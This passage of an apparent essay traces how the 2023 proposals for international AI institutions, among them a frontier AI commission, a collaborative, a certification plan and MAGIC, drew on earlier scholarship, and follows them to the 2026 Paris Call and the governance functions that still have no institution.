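| Commission on Frontier AI | Miailhe's panel | A call by Martin Rees and others for a G20 panel on technological change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | None | OpenAI, Marcus and Reuel, Rumman Chowdhury, The Elders, the UN Secretary-General |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The US National Security Commission on AI | Ian Hogarth, the Tony Blair Institute, Arthur Spirling |
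| AI Safety Project | None | Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Samuel Hammond |

On this evidence, the paper looks mostly like a response to the public debate of that spring. Its Commission resembles the panel that Kemp and others designed in 2019 at least as closely as it does Miailhe's, but the paper does not cite Kemp.

The list of authors suggests a much closer connection. Allan Dafoe's 2018 agenda had set out possible agencies ranging from one that only wrote standards to one that owned the technology. He was still presenting the Oxford centre's work in Dafoe and Prunkl's recorded seminar *2a. AI Governance and Ethics* (2020), and he later moved to Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he joined OpenAI. Robert Trager had co-written the 2022 model in which a leading state shares technology with a rival that stays out of the race. The Collaborative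 would make a similar offer to countries that accepted safety rules, although the paper does not cite the model.

The best evidence of when the project began is in the acknowledgements, which thank participants at seminars in September 2022 and June 2023 for discussing early work. The first seminar took place about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the project cannot have begun as a reaction to it. The acknowledgements do not specify which of the four institutions the early work covered.

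Ho and colleagues also changed the purpose of what they borrowed. They cited the Atomic Development Authority as an example of an organisation that holds a powerful technology. Its purpose in 1946 was to keep that technology out of national hands, whereas the Collaborative would spread AI to more countries.

### Where the certification plan came from

Trager and colleagues' "International AI Organization" has the same name as the body Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018, but Trager and colleagues' bibliography does not list Erdélyi and Goldsmith. It also omits Kemp, Nindler, Chesterman, and Zaidi and Dafoe. The shared name is probably a coincidence, since it is an obvious choice and the two bodies would have done different jobs.

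The plan draws on earlier research about races and verification. For example, it cites Stafford, Trager and Dafoe for the idea that countries behind in a race may have the strongest reason to cut corners, and Shavit for ways to check that a developer trained a model on the declared hardware. Another co-author, Allison Carnegie, had studied how the IAEA protects intelligence that governments share with it. The plan suggests similar precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and limits on how many staff see sensitive material, and takes them directly from research on the IAEA rather than from an earlier proposal for AI.

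The certification plan may have drawn on work it does not cite. Its bibliography omits the 2019 submission to the UN, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the plan's twelve authors, had co-written that submission with Kemp. Proposals by the same person could also have different aims. Marcus argued for a "CERN for AI" in 2017 and for an international agency in 2023, but the first was meant to teach machines to read and the second to make AI safe. His co-author Anka Reuel then worked on the certification plan, so some of the 2023 proposals influenced each other.

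Trager was already working on these questions in January 2023, when he and Chris Morris presented a comparison of ways to govern powerful technologies. The University of Oxford's *A Qualitative Analysis of International Governance Approaches to Powerful Technologies* (2023) summarises it. They noted that thinkers of the early nuclear era had preferred an international monopoly, which needs less intrusive monitoring but may weaken national sovereignty. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a monopoly with non-proliferation and verification, and thought it too soon to tell which would be most feasible for AI. In 2023, Ho and colleagues had cited a working paper by the same three researchers.

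In 2023, Oliver Guest proposed an agency that would verify limits on AI training using visits to data centres and mechanisms built into chips. Maas and Villalobos report that Guest based it on an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky.

MAGIC's source is harder to identify. The proposal closely resembles the single international project that Dewey discussed in 2015, and the review places the two side by side but does not report that Miotti drew on Dewey. Miotti and Dewey could have independently taken the idea of a monopoly from the 1946 plans.

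### What the earlier proposals had lacked

Most early treaty writers could not define which research an agency should control. Computing power provided a usable definition in 2023. OpenAI, Trager and colleagues, Miotti and the campaign group PauseAI all suggested some kind of threshold above which international rules would apply.

However, a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of this fall comes from better algorithms, so Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold over time.

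The 2023 proposals also focused on a few companies, whereas Wilson's treaty would have covered dangerous laboratories in three fields and Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog would have searched for AGI projects everywhere. By then only a handful of developers could afford the largest training runs, so a regulator could leave most AI research alone.

Employees of several of these companies helped write the proposed rules that might apply to them. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote the four-institution paper, and two Microsoft employees co-wrote the certification plan. Their knowledge was useful, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors. But large companies can afford licences and audits more easily than small ones. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected that central control of the most advanced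 models would favour laboratories that were already powerful, as well as criminals willing to steal the models.

Trade restrictions had precedents in Dafoe's "WTO" model, which included sanctions, and in the conditions that nuclear suppliers had long attached to their exports. Trager and colleagues added a detailed account of how access to markets could be used to enforce AI standards without a vote in the UN Security Council. This only partly answered the objection that Nindler's agency depended on a council where the leading AI powers have vetoes, because the United States and China are also two of the largest markets.

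The method also changed. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, argued that analogies with aviation, particle physics and nuclear technology were only a useful start. Ho wanted researchers to decide first which risks and benefits need international management, then which functions this requires, and only then which organisation could perform them, whereas many earlier writers had started with the organisation.

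### Whether ChatGPT explains the wave

The rival explanation is that earlier scholarship had little influence on the 2023 proposals. On this account, ChatGPT alarmed the public, company leaders called for international rules, and researchers supplied vocabulary for a demand that already existed. The timing fits this account well. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, noted that within about a week in April, Google's chief executive said the world would eventually need AI treaties, The Economist published Marcus and Reuel's proposal, and the Financial Times suggested giving an intergovernmental organisation control of some AI research.

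Marcus and Reuel opened their 2023 proposal with ChatGPT. Ho and colleagues wrote that people had begun to call for global institutions and gave seven examples, all from 2023. Trager and colleagues began with statements from companies, governments and the UN.

*The AI power paradox* (2023), by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, describes a world transformed by AI in 2035, which they say would have seemed purely fictional a year before they wrote. They proposed a scientific body, cooperation between the United States and China, and a board that would try to keep AI from upsetting international stability, partly by stopping companies from moving between countries to escape rules.

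But ChatGPT cannot explain the seminar of September 2022 or Stafford and Trager's paper of the same year. The public alarm was also partly connected to the older research. Rees, who called for a panel in March 2023, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Altman had praised Bostrom's book on superintelligence in a 2015 blog post.

ChatGPT therefore best explains why so many proposals appeared at once and why officials paid attention. Earlier research better explains the details of some proposals, especially those in the two long papers and Guest's plan for an agency. There is little sign that it shaped Marcus and Reuel's article, whose models could have come directly from the nuclear and aviation agencies. OpenAI's statement falls somewhere in between, since its authors knew the earlier ideas about superintelligence but spent only a few lines on their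 proposed agency.

Some scholars also gained direct access to governments. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the 2019 UN submission and *The Windfall Clause*, worked at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) describes Trager speaking at the AI summit in Seoul. He wanted developers and computing providers to report internationally, so that a company could not escape national rules by splitting a training run between countries. Governments have not set up such a system, so access to officials is weak evidence of influence on policy.

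### From proposals to the Paris Call

Trager and colleagues hoped a summit would start a process to agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months. They pointed out that 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. The first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, led to a scientific report but no such organisation.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an IAEA for AI soon after OpenAI published it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His advisory board considered an agency, but its 2024 report did not recommend founding one. The Carnegie paper predicted several overlapping institutions instead of one, which is what has happened. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, thought a single agency would struggle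 with AI's varied problems and the UN's divided membership.

Later designs have built on the proposals of 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) combines an agency that would monitor national regulators with a rule that only certified countries could import advanced chips. The rule is close to the export half of Trager and colleagues' plan. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites Trager and colleagues, recommends a "conditional" treaty under which developers could train models above a computing threshold only with strict oversight. A network of national safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable.

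The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues had suggested requiring developers to have a licence. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

The commitments governments have signed are weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI's commitments in Paris are far weaker than the measures its leaders said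 in 2023 the world would probably need, though they were writing about future superintelligence.

Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

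### Which functions still have no institution

Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international institutions might perform, and Maas and Villalobos added emergency response in their review. As of late 2026, only the first function in this table clearly has its own international institution for advanced AI.

| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report | Government approval of the findings |
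| Set safety standards | Voluntary codes and technical standards | Binding global limits |
| Help countries apply standards | UNESCO's tools for its ethics recommendation | Similar help with the most capable systems |
| Research AI safety | Cooperation between national institutes | A joint laboratory |
| Develop advanced AI together | Regional computing projects | A joint developer |
| Give countries access to AI | Companies' products | A guarantee that access will continue |
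| Monitor compliance | National and European regulators | International inspectors |
| Control chips and other inputs | National export controls | A shared register of chips |
| Respond to emergencies | The Paris Call's promise to share alerts | A body that coordinates the response |

A framework that met Guterres's deadline could formally create some of these bodies, but developing the ability to monitor what data centres compute would take longer, perhaps the five years that Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated. An agreement reached by November 2027 would probably have to start with checks that already work, such as counting chips, and add stricter limits as verification improved.
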